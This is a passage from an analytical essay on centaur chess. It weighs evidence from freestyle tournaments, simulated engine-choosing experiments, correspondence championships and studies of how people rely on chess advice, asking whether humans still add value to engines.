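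Chess skill probably mattered less because engines removed most of the errors that separate strong players from weak ones. Krakowski and colleagues graded the moves with Stockfish 10 and found that very bad moves were 16% as common in centaur games as in conventional ones.

### Was skill with engines a separate skill?

A player's earlier centaur results predicted later ones much better than the player's chess rating did. Players whose record was one standard deviation better were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game. This held when Krakowski and colleagues allowed for the number of centaur games a person had played, so experience alone did not explain it. People who had used more different engines also lost less often.

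However, a good record could also reflect a faster computer or a better opening book, and Krakowski and colleagues controlled for neither. They argue that successful players were good at selecting and tuning their engines, but they could not find a single explanation of exactly how people add value in engine tournaments.

They next tested whether skill with engines was related to chess skill. They found no clear relationship in centaur tournaments (p = 0.34) and a negative one in engine tournaments, though the negative result came from 84 games and narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.06). They concluded that skill with engines was unrelated, or even negatively related, to ordinary chess strength.

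This test compares each player with himself at other times to see whether his results with engines improve when his rating rises. If a grandmaster were better at centaur chess than a club player throughout the period, but neither player's rating changed, the test would not detect the difference.

The negative result in engine tournaments does not support Cowen's explanation either, because the engine plays the whole game and nobody can override it. In centaur games, where players can override the engine, higher-rated players lost slightly less often.

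### Who enters such tournaments?

The people who enter freestyle tournaments are not a random sample of chess players. Someone rated 1500 who knows little about engines doesn't have much reason to play against grandmasters with computers. Someone who has spent years experimenting with engines, as the two amateurs of ZackS had, may have more reason to enter. A grandmaster may enter without any such experience.

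The weaker chess players among the entrants therefore probably knew more about engines than the stronger ones, which could hide a benefit of chess skill. Suppose chess skill and engine knowledge both help, and people enter only if they have plenty of at least one. The grandmasters and the amateurs could then do equally well, and chess ratings would appear not to matter, even though any of the amateurs would have done better with a grandmaster's understanding of chess.

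Krakowski and colleagues compared average ratings to check whether stronger or weaker players were more likely to enter centaur tournaments. In 2005, the first year of these tournaments, the players in their sample averaged 2462 in centaur events and 2487 in conventional ones. Krakowski and colleagues took the similarity as a sign that strong players had not stayed away at first. But everyone in the sample had entered a centaur or engine tournament at some point, so the comparison can't show how entrants differed from players who never took part.

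By 2014 the average player rating in centaur tournaments had fallen to 1928. Krakowski and colleagues think strong players left because their chess skill had lost its value, and they found similar results using only the tournaments from 2005 to 2008. Strong players may also have left because the PAL/CSS series, with its large prizes, ended in 2008.

The effective sample is also smaller than 905 games, because games by the same person are not independent evidence about the value of that person's skill. The model allows for each player's national federation, and the 112 players come from 39 federations, so there are on average only about three players per federation to compare with one another.

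Krakowski and colleagues found background information on 12 of the 20 tournament winners in their sample. Ten had studied computer science or a related subject. Only six had an official chess rating, and those ratings averaged 1994. They consider this average modest, but it is slightly above Althöfer's rating and well above that of most club players. Without similar information about the losers, we can't tell whether people with a computing background won more often or entered more often.

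The study is therefore good evidence that a centaur player does not need a grandmaster's strength, but it provides little evidence about whether a beginner could do the job. It also does not show whether the players did better than their engines would have done alone, since they mostly played other people with engines. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026), a survey of chess research, treats Krakowski and colleagues' results as evidence that the human contribution can move from playing chess to selecting and configuring engines.

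### A simulated 3-Hirn

Shoresh and Loewenstein tested for synergy directly by replacing the people with programs. One member of their team was a version of Maia rated 1900, a program trained to predict human players' moves. The other was Leela, which had learned chess only by playing against itself. Neither program searched ahead. In the first experiment, they used a version of Leela about as strong as Maia.

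The rules were nearly those of Althöfer's 3-Hirn, but a third program was the chooser. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish at a weak setting, playing each of 500 opening positions once with each colour.

Shoresh and Loewenstein compared three kinds of chooser:

- **The expert** was a stronger version of Stockfish that evaluated both proposed moves and chose the one it rated higher.
- **The trained chooser** was a neural network that began with no knowledge of chess. It saw the position but not the proposed moves, and decided only whether to trust Maia or Leela.
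- **The approximate oracle** played out a game after each proposed move, using the stronger team member and the actual opponent, and then chose the move that led to the better result.

They trained the network by trial and error. Whenever Maia and Leela disagreed in a training game, they continued the game once from each proposed move, with the current version of the network making the later choices. They then used the results to train the next version.

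| Player or team | Share of points | Difference from Maia alone, in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 | −36 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 | 0 |
| Team with the expert, shallowest search | 0.4775 | +55 |
| Team with the expert, best result | 0.501 | +71 |
| Team with the trained chooser | 0.5435 | +101 |
| Team with the approximate oracle | 0.799 | +311 |

The rating differences were calculated with the Elo formula. Every chooser in the table produced synergy. The trained chooser gained about half as much as Althöfer claimed to have gained himself with real engines.

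Shoresh and Loewenstein report that the trained chooser led the expert by 2.95 standard errors. A simple calculation that counts every game as a win or a loss gives that figure for the lead over the expert with the shallowest search, but only about 1.9 standard errors for the lead over the best expert result. Taking draws into account would strengthen the evidence somewhat, but it is still less certain that the trained chooser beat the best expert than that it beat the weakest one.

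The oracle's score shows that Maia and Leela often proposed a much better move than the one the other choosers picked. But some of the oracle's 311-point gain came from knowing how its opponent would reply, so no chooser could match it in a real game.

### Why did a stronger expert choose little better?

Playing alone with its deepest search, the expert would have scored 0.942 against the same opponent, which makes it more than 500 rating points stronger than Maia. But when it could only choose between Maia's and Leela's moves, searching deeper raised the team's score from 0.4775 to at most 0.501.

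Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to a "curse of knowledge", the difficulty an expert has in allowing for what others don't know. The expert evaluates a move as if the expert would play the rest of the game itself, but Maia and Leela will propose all the later moves. Suppose the team has two moves to choose from. One wins by force, but only if the team then finds eight exact moves in a row. The other keeps a small, safe advantage. The expert chooses the first because it would find all eight. If neither Maia nor Leela proposes the third of those eight, the team may lose a game it could have won slowly.

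The strongest expert would be the best possible chooser for a single decision, but in a whole game it also matters who will play the next moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that the curse of knowledge is the probable explanation, but they did not test it separately.

Another experiment supports this. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues paired a strong program with a version of Maia trained on the games of players rated 1100. A coin flip before each move decided which of the two would play it, and they could not consult each other. The strong program therefore had to leave positions that its weak partner could handle.

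Hamade and colleagues built three programs that took this partner into account. When each program's team played Leela's, with the same kind of partner on both sides, all three programs' teams scored higher, although Leela was far stronger in ordinary chess. One program, which looked a short way ahead and considered who might make each of the next moves, won 66% of the points in the team matches but only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess.

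The program's own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, losing an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning probability per move, compared with 1.16. But its Maia partner lost only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's lost 4.21. Some of this difference came from giving the opposing Maia harder problems rather than from helping its own partner. Either way, the program won because it could predict how the weak players would behave, and the trained chooser may have had much the same advantage over the expert.

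### What did the trained chooser know about chess?

The network received no rules and no proposed moves, but it could have learned some chess from the results of its games. To check this, Shoresh and Loewenstein measured which squares it gave most weight to. It gave more weight to pieces than to empty squares, and more to pieces under attack than to other pieces, although it was never given the rules for how pieces move. It gave no special weight to the squares involved in Maia's or Leela's proposals, so the researchers found no evidence that it was predicting those moves and evaluating them.

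They concluded that a chooser needs some knowledge of the game, even if less than the advisers have. The evidence is indirect. The network learned something about attacked pieces, but this does not prove that it needed to. A more convincing test would be to remove that information and see whether the team got worse.

They also tested whether the network was following a rule that people could understand. They described each position by 15 numbers, such as the move number, the material on each side and how many legal moves each player had. On average, the network chose Maia later in the game and when the opponent had fewer legal moves, but no single number made much difference.

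A second network, trained to copy the first using only these 15 numbers, still raised the team's score to 0.47. Working out most of the numbers takes little more than knowing the rules of chess and some counting. A simpler model, which gave each number a fixed weight and added them up, chose the same program every time and did not raise the score. So a chooser may not need a master's understanding of positions, but it does need to combine simple facts in a complicated way. A person could hardly do that calculation at the board, though someone who had watched the same two engines for thousands of games might develop a feel for it.

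### When one partner is much stronger

Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia the same and replaced Leela with three successively stronger versions. They also strengthened the opponent each time, so that Leela alone always scored about 50%.

With the first of these versions, both choosers still improved on Leela alone, but the expert now did better than the trained chooser. With the two stronger versions, neither chooser produced any synergy, as the break-even model predicts.

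The oracle still gained a good deal in every case, so Maia continued to propose some valuable moves that Leela missed. The oracle rarely chose Maia's moves, however. Shoresh and Loewenstein inferred that a few decisions mattered a great deal, and that these would be hard to learn because most training examples favour the stronger partner.

Knowing the advisers helped more than knowing chess when Maia and Leela were about equally strong, but not when Leela was somewhat stronger, which also limits what one can conclude from the evenly matched team. The trained chooser had about the same amount of training in both cases, and it might have needed more for the harder task of choosing when Leela was stronger.

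### Do the two studies conflict?

Shoresh and Loewenstein present their results partly as a reply to Krakowski and colleagues, who concluded that engines had made traditional chess skill obsolete in these tournaments and that people now contributed by selecting and tuning the engines. In Shoresh and Loewenstein's simulation, by contrast, a humanlike player improved the team by proposing moves, and even the chooser that started from nothing seems to have learned some chess.

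The two conclusions can be reconciled because they concern different ranges of skill. Krakowski and colleagues studied tournament players, most of whom already knew a good deal of chess, and found that additional strength made little difference. Shoresh and Loewenstein started with a network that had no knowledge of chess. Both results would follow if a chooser needs some basic understanding but gains little from further skill. The expert's choices also improved little as it searched deeper, which fits this explanation.

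Some evidence also suggests that it helps to know the engines. The trained chooser learned when to trust Maia and when to trust Leela, and the centaur players who had used more engines lost fewer games. Althöfer's failure with an unfamiliar pair of engines at AEGON in 1996 fits this, though that was only one tournament.

The simulation is a less certain guide to what a person could do. No people took part, and Maia only imitates their moves. Neither adviser searched ahead, so their proposals contained tactical mistakes that ordinary engines would avoid. Shoresh and Loewenstein also trained each chooser for one pair of programs and one opponent. A chooser may have learned partly which positions that opponent played badly, and might be of little use with other advisers. A freestyle player who changed engines between tournaments would likewise have had to learn some of the new engines' tendencies.

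## Does a person still add anything to modern engines?

By Regan's estimates, the best engines of 2013 played almost as well on their own as the freestyle finalists of 2007–08 had with engines' help. Even during the PAL/CSS tournaments, the teams' advantage depended on the measure used. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* ranks performances from those tournaments together with about as many by engines playing alone between 2005 and 2008. Freestyle entrants produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish 4's choice of move, but they did slightly worse than the engines on two measures of average error. Teams steered towards forcing positions, where most strong players find the same move, so some of their agreement with Stockfish may come from the positions rather than better play.

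### Centaurs against unaided engines in 2014

InfinityChess, an internet chess server, let centaurs and engines compete directly in its Freestyle Battle, which ran from February to April 2014. Each of the thirty invited entrants played one game against every other, with 90 minutes per game and 15 seconds added per move. Before each round, entrants chose either to enter their moves by hand, as centaurs, or to let an engine play automatically with an opening book they had prepared.

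*The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports the results after 18 of the 29 rounds. Sixteen entrants had played only as centaurs, two had relied entirely on engines, and the other 12 had switched between the two. In the 96 games between a centaur and an unaided engine, the centaurs won 24, drew 59 and lost 13.

That score of 53.5–42.5 corresponds to a lead of 40 rating points, with a standard error of 22. But the centaurs had White in 54 of the 96 games. If both colours count equally, the lead falls to 31 points, about one and a half standard errors. The centaurs were probably a little stronger, though chance could explain this lead.

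Nickel thought the centaurs gained their advantage mainly by exploiting the opening. Twenty of their 24 wins came with White, and they scored about 65% with White but only 44% with Black. However, the engines also scored more with White (56%) than with Black (35%). The results would look the same if White had an advantage whoever was playing and centaurs were slightly stronger with either colour, so they don't show in which part of the game the person helped.

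The centaurs' score also varied with the engine they faced:

| Engine playing alone | Games | Centaur wins | Draws | Centaur losses | Centaurs' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Houdini 4 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |

Cryptic was a private engine that two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran on very powerful computers. Its sponsor was the person behind Zor_champ, the winner of the 2006 freestyle tournament. The centaurs scored only 50% in their 30 games against Cryptic, so their whole lead came from the other 66 games, where they scored 58%. Nickel attributed Cryptic's good results in engine tournaments to its hardware. If he was right, extra processors could make up for the lack of a person, though 30 games are too few to be sure.

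Some of the other engines may have been easy opponents. Nine entrants who normally played as centaurs let an engine play for them when they were busy. They had no particular reason to prepare an opening book as carefully as someone who ran an engine in every round.

*Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (The Week in Chess, 2014) reports that Anson Williams's team won with 20.5 points from 29 games, a point ahead of Alvin Alcala. Both were centaurs, but the final standings add little to the comparison because about five-sixths of the field were centaurs too.

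### What the person did, and what it cost

Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster, listed the ways a person could still help. They could decide how long to spend on a position, analyse critical lines more deeply, compare several engines, choose between moves that an engine rated as equal, and apply their knowledge of pawn structures. Most of these tasks involve managing the search rather than finding moves.

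A person could also prepare for a particular opponent. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes how Alcala prepared for a game against Akhtar, an entry that played automatically. A few rounds earlier, another centaur had beaten Akhtar's French Defence, a common reply when White opens with the king's pawn. Alcala expected Akhtar to repeat the opening and chose a line that he thought gave White more winning chances against engines. This preparation exploited a fixed opening book, which Akhtar's owner could have changed between rounds.

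However, Nickel listed several disadvantages for centaurs. They lost time operating their programs, and sometimes made mistakes doing so or misread the output. An engine gained 15 seconds on every book move by playing it instantly, and could keep calculating throughout the opponent's turn. Nickel also thought that an engine might find a key move because nobody had interrupted its search.

A grandmaster with a weaker engine fared worse in a short match later that year. *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* (2014) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, lost to Stockfish 1–3. He scored half a point in the first two games, with help from Rybka, an older engine. He scored another half point in the other two, which he played without a computer but with Stockfish starting a pawn down. Two games are too few to measure what Nakamura added to Rybka, but they suggest that great chess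 skill did not easily make up for an older, weaker engine.

### Cowen and Kasparov

In 2013 Tyler Cowen, who had once used freestyle chess as a model for future jobs, was among those who found it hard to see a major advantage for centaurs over engines alone. They thought any significant advantage was unlikely to last much longer. Kasparov disagreed in a conversation with Cowen published on 10 May 2017, saying he was confident that a centaur with an appropriate operator could outperform the top supercomputers.

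Both claims could be true. Cowen was predicting the size of the advantage, which could shrink to almost nothing and still leave a few exceptional operators ahead. Kasparov's claim is also hard to refute, because any centaur's loss can be blamed on having the wrong operator. A fair test would have to name the operators in advance and give the engine playing alone the same hardware and opening book.

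In 2018 the writer James Bridle wrote that an average player with an average computer can beat the most sophisticated supercomputer. That fairly described how people remembered the 2005 tournament, but by 2018 there was little reason to believe it.

In the same year, avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, reported the opposite view, held by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on technology. Gwern saw no chance that a useful combination of person and machine would last more than ten years, because people would soon be only a liability. One reader replied that games with few options and no hidden information are a poor basis for such a general claim. Chess itself doesn't fit the ten-year limit very well, since Althöfer's 3-Hirn was already well ahead of its better engine in 1992 and freestyle teams probably still had an advantage 15 years later.

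### An engine wins in 2017

When Kasparov's remarks appeared, InfinityChess was running another large tournament, the Ultimate Challenge, with $20,000 in prizes. About 60 players had signed up, roughly a third of them freestyle players. Zor, an engine entry, came first. The best centaur, the German correspondence player Roland del Rio, came third under the name Thomas_A_Anderson.

This is a less clear reversal of 2014 than it looks, because the leaders were very close. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, Ozymandias, a freestyle player who took part in the event, calculated performance ratings while it was still being played. He left out games that ended in a forfeit or a broken connection, and corrected results that mouse slips had decided. After 20 games Zor had 11.5 points and del Rio 11. Their performance ratings differed by 11 points, and the standard error of that difference is about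 36, even though the many draws make it smaller.

Zor also had some luck with its opponents. After 12 games, Ozymandias noted that Zor had met two entrants rated more than 200 points lower, which none of its closest rivals had. Up to move 26, the second entrant followed a line that had already lost to Zor four rounds earlier.

Del Rio believed that the tie-break rules had put him third and might have cost him thousands of dollars. In *$20,000 ICUC*, a forum discussion about the tournament, he complained that the tie-break depended on results between other players. An opponent from his first round had later left the tournament, and that game added nothing to his tie-break score.

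Ozymandias's table allows a better comparison than the final standings, because some entrants played both as centaurs and with an engine playing automatically. Nine of them played at least four games in each mode. Five had a higher performance rating with the engine alone, and four did as centaurs. The average difference between the two modes was less than one rating point.

This comparison has the same people on both sides, probably with much the same equipment. However, the standard error of the average is about 16 points, so the result is compatible with an advantage or a disadvantage of 30 points, roughly the size of the centaurs' lead in 2014. The entrants also chose when to switch. If they took over by hand against the hardest opponents, or only when they had time, that could hide a real effect or create a false one. The recorded modes were also unreliable, and Ozymandias had to correct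 them in eight games.

Ozymandias drew a similar conclusion from watching the event. He still thought a centaur played better than an engine, but by so little that the choice was now "more a question of style than one of strength".

### Correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, players send each other their moves by post or through a server, and have days to think about each one. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), which runs the world championship, normally allows 30 to 60 days for every ten moves. It also allows engines, and tablebases, which give the correct move in endgames that computers have solved. Other organisations, including the United States Chess Federation and the website Chess.com, forbid engines. A ban is hard to enforce because nobody can watch a player who is thinking at home for a week.

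The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) describes its events as a hybrid competition in which people supply the strategy and machines supply the accuracy. Its championship has therefore continued the experiment in human-computer play that freestyle chess began, but gives the person far more time. In a 2014 report, Nickel described freestyle as similar to correspondence chess except for the time limit, and several leading freestyle entrants played both.

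Success in either correspondence or freestyle chess did not guarantee success in the other. In 2017 Ozymandias recognised three freestyle players among the highest-rated players on the ICCF's list, but considered only Nickel still competitive at freestyle. Del Rio's third place that year is a counterexample. A correspondence player can spend a weekend on one decision, while a freestyle player has to know quickly which decisions deserve the time.

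Few active players describe their methods in detail, because their rivals would read the description. Jef Kaan, a Dutch correspondence player who took part in the Ultimate Challenge, partly described his in the discussion afterwards. He used an opening book he had built and analysed himself, and he compared several engines at critical points. If one suggested an aggressive move that fit his own feeling that an attack was possible, he played it, because he thought Stockfish still had positional weaknesses.

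Althöfer had played List-3-Hirn in much the same way 20 years earlier, choosing the plan and leaving the individual moves to the engines. Kaan thought his method made him stronger than an engine, but Ozymandias was not convinced. He looked at two wins he took to be Kaan's and thought poor opening books had already hurt the losing side in both.

Patrik Schoupal, a Czech who was among the leading centaurs of 2017, was more pessimistic. In the same discussion he wrote that engines had become strong enough to hold a draw without help, and that a person could no longer find improvements the engines had missed. He thought he might stop playing. Del Rio disagreed in Schoupal's case. He enjoyed Schoupal's games because they contained moves and strategies that were not an engine's first choice. Both could be right, since a move can be original without being better than the engine's.

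The results of the world championship suggest that the players are now almost impossible to separate:

| Final | Years | Champions |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2015–2018 | 1 |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 1 |
| 31st | 2019–2022 | 3 |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 1 |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 10 |

Three players also shared second place in both the 30th and the 32nd final. The number of champions only roughly measures how close the players were, because it depends on the tie-break rules as well as the scores. Still, ten people are unlikely to share a title after a contest of about three years unless decisive games were very rare.

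### When nearly every game is a draw

Nelson Hernandez, who played on Williams's freestyle team, gave an explanation for the draws. If the starting position is a draw with correct play, as most experts believe, a player can win only if the opponent makes a mistake that changes the result. A person can therefore help only by preventing such mistakes on their own side or by creating positions in which the opponent is more likely to make one.

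When the engines on both sides hardly ever make such mistakes, a person can improve very little, and the results are no longer a useful measure of what the person contributes.

Ozymandias guessed that the entrants in a top freestyle league would each lose about one game in 50. Suppose, for example, that two such engines play each other, so that each wins 2% of the games and the other 96% are draws. If a person joined one side and prevented half of its losses, that would be an impressive contribution, because the engine is far stronger than any human.

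The team now wins 2% of the games, loses 1% and draws 97%. Its expected score is 50.5%, equivalent to a lead of 3.5 rating points. In 1,200 games it would win about 24 and lose about 12, a difference of just two standard errors. Even the whole Ultimate Challenge, with about 60 entrants, had only 781 games.

Draws also make results less random, which by itself would make a given lead easier to detect, but they limit how large the lead can be. If 97% of games end in draws, even a team that wins all the others scores only 51.5%, a lead of about 10 rating points. The gain of 200 points that Althöfer claimed for 3-Hirn would be impossible at that draw rate, however well the person chose.

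The few decisive games are also poor evidence of who plays better chess. Thomas Zipproth, who developed the Cerebellum opening book, thought that most wins in the Ultimate Challenge came from errors in opening books or from games against weak entrants. He warned that mouse slips and lost connections would dominate the results unless players could avoid them. Human involvement adds such mistakes, so centaurs might do worse in a tournament even if their chess decisions were better.

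Players suggested several ways to get more decisive games. Hernandez proposed starting from positions that the organisers would choose by set criteria and keep secret until shortly before the game. Ozymandias wanted each pair of opponents to play both sides of the same opening. He also wanted to exclude lines that engines had shown to be draws in practice, such as the Marshall Attack, a defence in which Black gives up a pawn for active play.

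Correspondence players have already tried random starting positions, in the form known as Chess960. These positions spared Althöfer the opening preparation against Yusupov in 1997, but they haven't removed the ties in correspondence play. Eight players shared the ICCF's ninth Chess960 World Cup, which ended in 2023. More recently, Iurii Koshmak was the sole winner of a seven-player final that ran from August 2022 to 9 June 2026, according to KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026). This one result doesn't tell us much about the value of his own decisions.

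Grading the moves, as Regan did, avoids the need for decisive games, but the grading engine must be better than the players. If a centaur overrules the best engine available and that engine also does the grading, it will normally count the move as a mistake. Only a later engine or a very long analysis could show that the person was right.

Researchers could instead record every position in which a person rejected the engine's first choice, and have strong engines play many games from that position after both the person's move and the engine's. This would skip the many moves on which the person and the engine agree, and would need far fewer human games than a tournament. It might still fail to find a difference if both moves led to easy draws.

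### Can a program do the choosing?

Althöfer originally wanted a program to make the choices, but he had no rules to give it. The simplest rule is a majority vote. By 2010 programmers had tried this in shogi, the Japanese form of chess, by letting several engines vote on each move.

The error model that explained the 3-Hirn also shows when voting among engines should help, without a person to recognise the better move. For example, three equally strong engines might each make a serious mistake on 4% of moves, independently of one another. If any two engines that are wrong propose the same wrong move, the majority is wrong on about 0.5% of moves, an eighth of the rate for one engine.

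Voting can't correct a mistake that every engine makes, so if half of each engine's mistakes occur in positions where all three go wrong, the majority is wrong on about 2.1% of moves. Voting also helps little when one engine is much better than the others. If one engine errs on 0.2% of moves and the other two on 4%, the majority errs on about 0.18% even when the mistakes are independent. A few shared mistakes between the two weaker engines would make the vote worse than the strongest engine alone.

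A vote among three engines takes three times as much computing as one engine, so a test of whether the voting itself helps would have to give the single engine all three computers or three times as much time.

DeepMind used a more selective rule for its team of AlphaZero players, picking one player for each opening, but the team was rated only about 20 points higher than its best member. The neural network that Shoresh and Loewenstein trained in 2025 produced a larger gain, but with two much weaker programs.

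*"Centaur chess" is now run by computers*, a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, presents the DeepMind team as the successor to the human centaur. Cowen recalls that the person's main job was often to decide which engine to trust when the engines disagreed. He thinks engines later became so strong that this no longer made sense. New engines that work on different principles have made the choice worthwhile again, but now a program makes it.

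It is reasonable to compare the DeepMind system's job to that of a human chooser, but the system did not compete against human choosers. It also often missed correct moves that one of its members had found, a mistake human choosers can make too.

Once a program can combine several engines and choose well between them, a centaur has to beat that program to show that the person adds anything. If a person discovers a reliable rule for choosing, a programmer can add it to the next version. The person can then contribute only what they know but cannot yet express as a rule or show with enough examples.

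### Fast games, slow games and misjudged positions in 2026

In fast games, a person now probably makes a strong engine worse. The drawbacks Nickel described were already noticeable at 90 minutes per game, and they matter more when there are only a few seconds per move. A person who has no time to investigate is unlikely to have a good reason to overrule the engine. Before the game, though, a person can still choose the engine and the opening book, which is the contribution Krakowski and colleagues emphasised.

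With several days per move, the person has time to investigate, and the drawbacks of operating the computers almost disappear. The best correspondence players may still prevent an occasional mistake, but the recent championship gives little sign of it, and any advantage must be small because nearly all games are draws. A player might also get the same benefit by letting a faster computer run for longer.

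A better test is unlikely soon. Kevin Plant, who administered the InfinityChess server, where centaurs played unaided engines in 2014 and 2017, lists it as suspended.

People are most likely to help in positions that engines misjudge. In 2017 Zipproth reported that for about a year and a half he had been able to resolve almost any difficult opening position by letting engines calculate. The exceptions were very closed positions, fortresses and some wrongly evaluated endgames. These positions were uncommon, so even a person who played them perfectly would seldom change a result. Engines have improved since then, and the DeepMind experiment suggests that training on such positions can remove many of the errors.

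In a game from the 2014 tournament, a person could have improved on the engines' judgment but missed the chance. Erdogan Günes, playing Black as a centaur, could have continued his attack with a queen check on h4. Several engines rated the resulting position as about equal, and Günes trusted them and exchanged pieces into an equal ending. The check would have won, because Black could later have advanced his pawns instead of saving a rook. He would have benefited from that sacrifice only about ten moves later.

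Nickel tested the position afterwards on an ordinary four-core computer. Stockfish needed three minutes to choose the check, and Houdini 4 needed 80 minutes. But when he entered the check and the next three moves by hand, Stockfish found the rook sacrifice in about half a minute. Günes had spent three and a half minutes on his decision, and during that time his opponent had seen the winning move in Komodo on his own screen.

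## When do people trust a chess adviser, and can they tell a misleading one?

Erdogan Günes could have won his 2014 game by rejecting the engines' advice at the critical moment. But a player who made a habit of rejecting it would lose more often, because the engines are usually right. Any measure of trust therefore has to take into account whether the advice was correct:

| | The player follows it | The player overrules it |
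|---|---|---|
| Right advice | The player benefits | The player gives up a good move (under-reliance) |
| Wrong advice | The player adopts the mistake (over-reliance) | The player avoids that mistake, but may make another |

A player relies well on an adviser by following its right advice and overruling its wrong advice. The share of advice a player follows doesn't measure this by itself. Suppose an adviser is right in 80 of 100 positions and three players each follow its advice 80 times. For simplicity, assume that overruling wrong advice always produces a good move and overruling right advice always produces a bad one.

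| Player | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Good moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises every mistake | 80 | 0 | 100 |
| Follows 80% at random | 64 | 16 | 68 |
| Overrules only good advice | 60 | 20 | 60 |

Someone who followed the advice every time would have played 80 good moves, so two of these players would have done better by doing the same.

To measure reliance, a researcher needs to know what the player would have done without the advice. Playing the engine's move doesn't show trust if the player had already chosen it. Researchers usually ask for the player's own answer first, then show the advice and let the player change the answer.

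Whether chess advice is right can depend on the player. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for people and recommends adapting them to weaker players. Shoresh and Loewenstein similarly suspected that their expert chooser's moves were too difficult for its weaker team members to follow up.

### Players ignore much good advice

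*Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice* reports an experiment at chess tournaments that used this two-step procedure, but with people as advisers instead of engines. Players evaluated positions from past games and could revise their answers after seeing those of a stronger or weaker player. The table shows how often the players were correct when the advice was good. The first and last columns are calculated from the reported gains.

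| Players | Before advice | After advice | If they had followed it whenever this was likely to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 41.2% | 50.8% | 63.2% |
| Weaker | 32.9% | 42.5% | 62.9% |

Stronger and weaker players both improved by 9.6 percentage points with advice, so the gap between them stayed the same, although good advice could have almost removed it. The stronger players achieved 44% of their possible gain and the weaker players only 32%. *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice* suggests that weaker players either were overconfident or preferred to follow their own judgement.

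The same players might have trusted an engine more than a human adviser. But some evidence from outside chess suggests that people also resist a program's advice when they feel sure of themselves. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an analysis of 206 decisions by 27 people, all cases where the person's first answer differed from an AI system's. Each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75). Someone who would adopt it half the time at one level of confidence would adopt it about 37% of the time at the next level up.

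This pattern remained after the researchers allowed for whether each answer was correct, so confidence influenced people's decisions beyond any link it had with being right. However, the researchers chose this analysis after the experiment, and the sample was small, at 27 people.

### Do explanations and confidence scores help?

An engine normally gives a move, an evaluation and a line of play, but no reason in words. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested whether reasons help people learn from a chess program's recommendations. They recruited people online who knew the rules and gave them up to ten practice puzzles, then five test puzzles. The puzzles involved forks, in which one piece attacks two others, and pins, in which a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one.

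During practice, participants who made a wrong move saw the recommended one. One group saw only this recommendation. A second group also saw an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and the third also saw an informative one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers wrote the explanations. Participants received no advice during the test.

The score for a puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds), so people scored more by making fewer mistakes and working faster.

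| Explanations during practice | People in the test | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 25 | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Informative | 25 | 0.126 | 0.129 |

Someone who solved a puzzle in the minimum two moves would score 0.129 if it took 30 seconds and 0.102 if it took 48 seconds. In the test, the difference between informative and empty explanations was statistically significant (p = 0.024), but the difference between informative explanations and none was not.

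People's opinions of the program did not match their results. The groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with it (p = 0.85), and those who had received informative explanations did not rate them as more informative. Shymanski and colleagues concluded that a satisfaction survey alone would not have revealed the difference in quality. But with fewer than 100 replies, the survey could have been too small to detect a modest difference in opinion.

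The test results are less secure than the p-value suggests. The researchers excluded 163 of the 371 test attempts because the person did not finish, took more than five minutes or made more than ten mistakes. If explanations affected who gave up, the exclusions could have changed the comparison. The program's recommendations were always right, so the experiment can't show whether explanations help people reject bad advice.

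Confidence scores may affect people more directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 200 people made decisions with AI advice. It did not involve chess, as far as the reported results show. Explanations made no measurable difference to how confident people felt, but the AI's displayed certainty did. People's confidence averaged about 5.9 on a seven-point scale when the AI showed high certainty and 5.6 when it showed low certainty. The effect was statistically clear (partial η² = 0.12), but it was only a quarter of a point.

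Such a score helps only if the program is less certain when it is more likely to be wrong. A chess engine's evaluation does not measure how certain the engine is. A player who took Rybka's high evaluation of a drawn fortress as a sign of certainty would have trusted it when it was wrong. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* recommends testing chess programs by comparing their stated confidence with the quality of their decisions. Researchers have studied this relationship more in people than in programs.

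### Sharing each move with a program

In hand-and-brain chess, one partner, the "brain", names a type of piece for each move, such as the knight. The other, the "hand", then chooses a legal move with a piece of that type.

In hand-and-brain chess, the brain names a type of piece and the hand chooses the move. This partial advice can go wrong even when the brain is strong. Hamade and colleagues studied the game with programs in both roles. If the partners prefer different moves by the same type of piece, the hand plays its own choice instead of the brain's. If the brain names a type the hand would not have moved, the hand may find the intended move or play a different one. Their most successful brain program caused its partner to play slightly worse moves than the partner would have chosen freely.

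In *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess*, Kevin Yang, a student and national master, described an experiment with eight human players that won him a Chessable research award in 2025. The later version of the study has 21 players, all from a local chess club, with online ratings from 400 to 2200.

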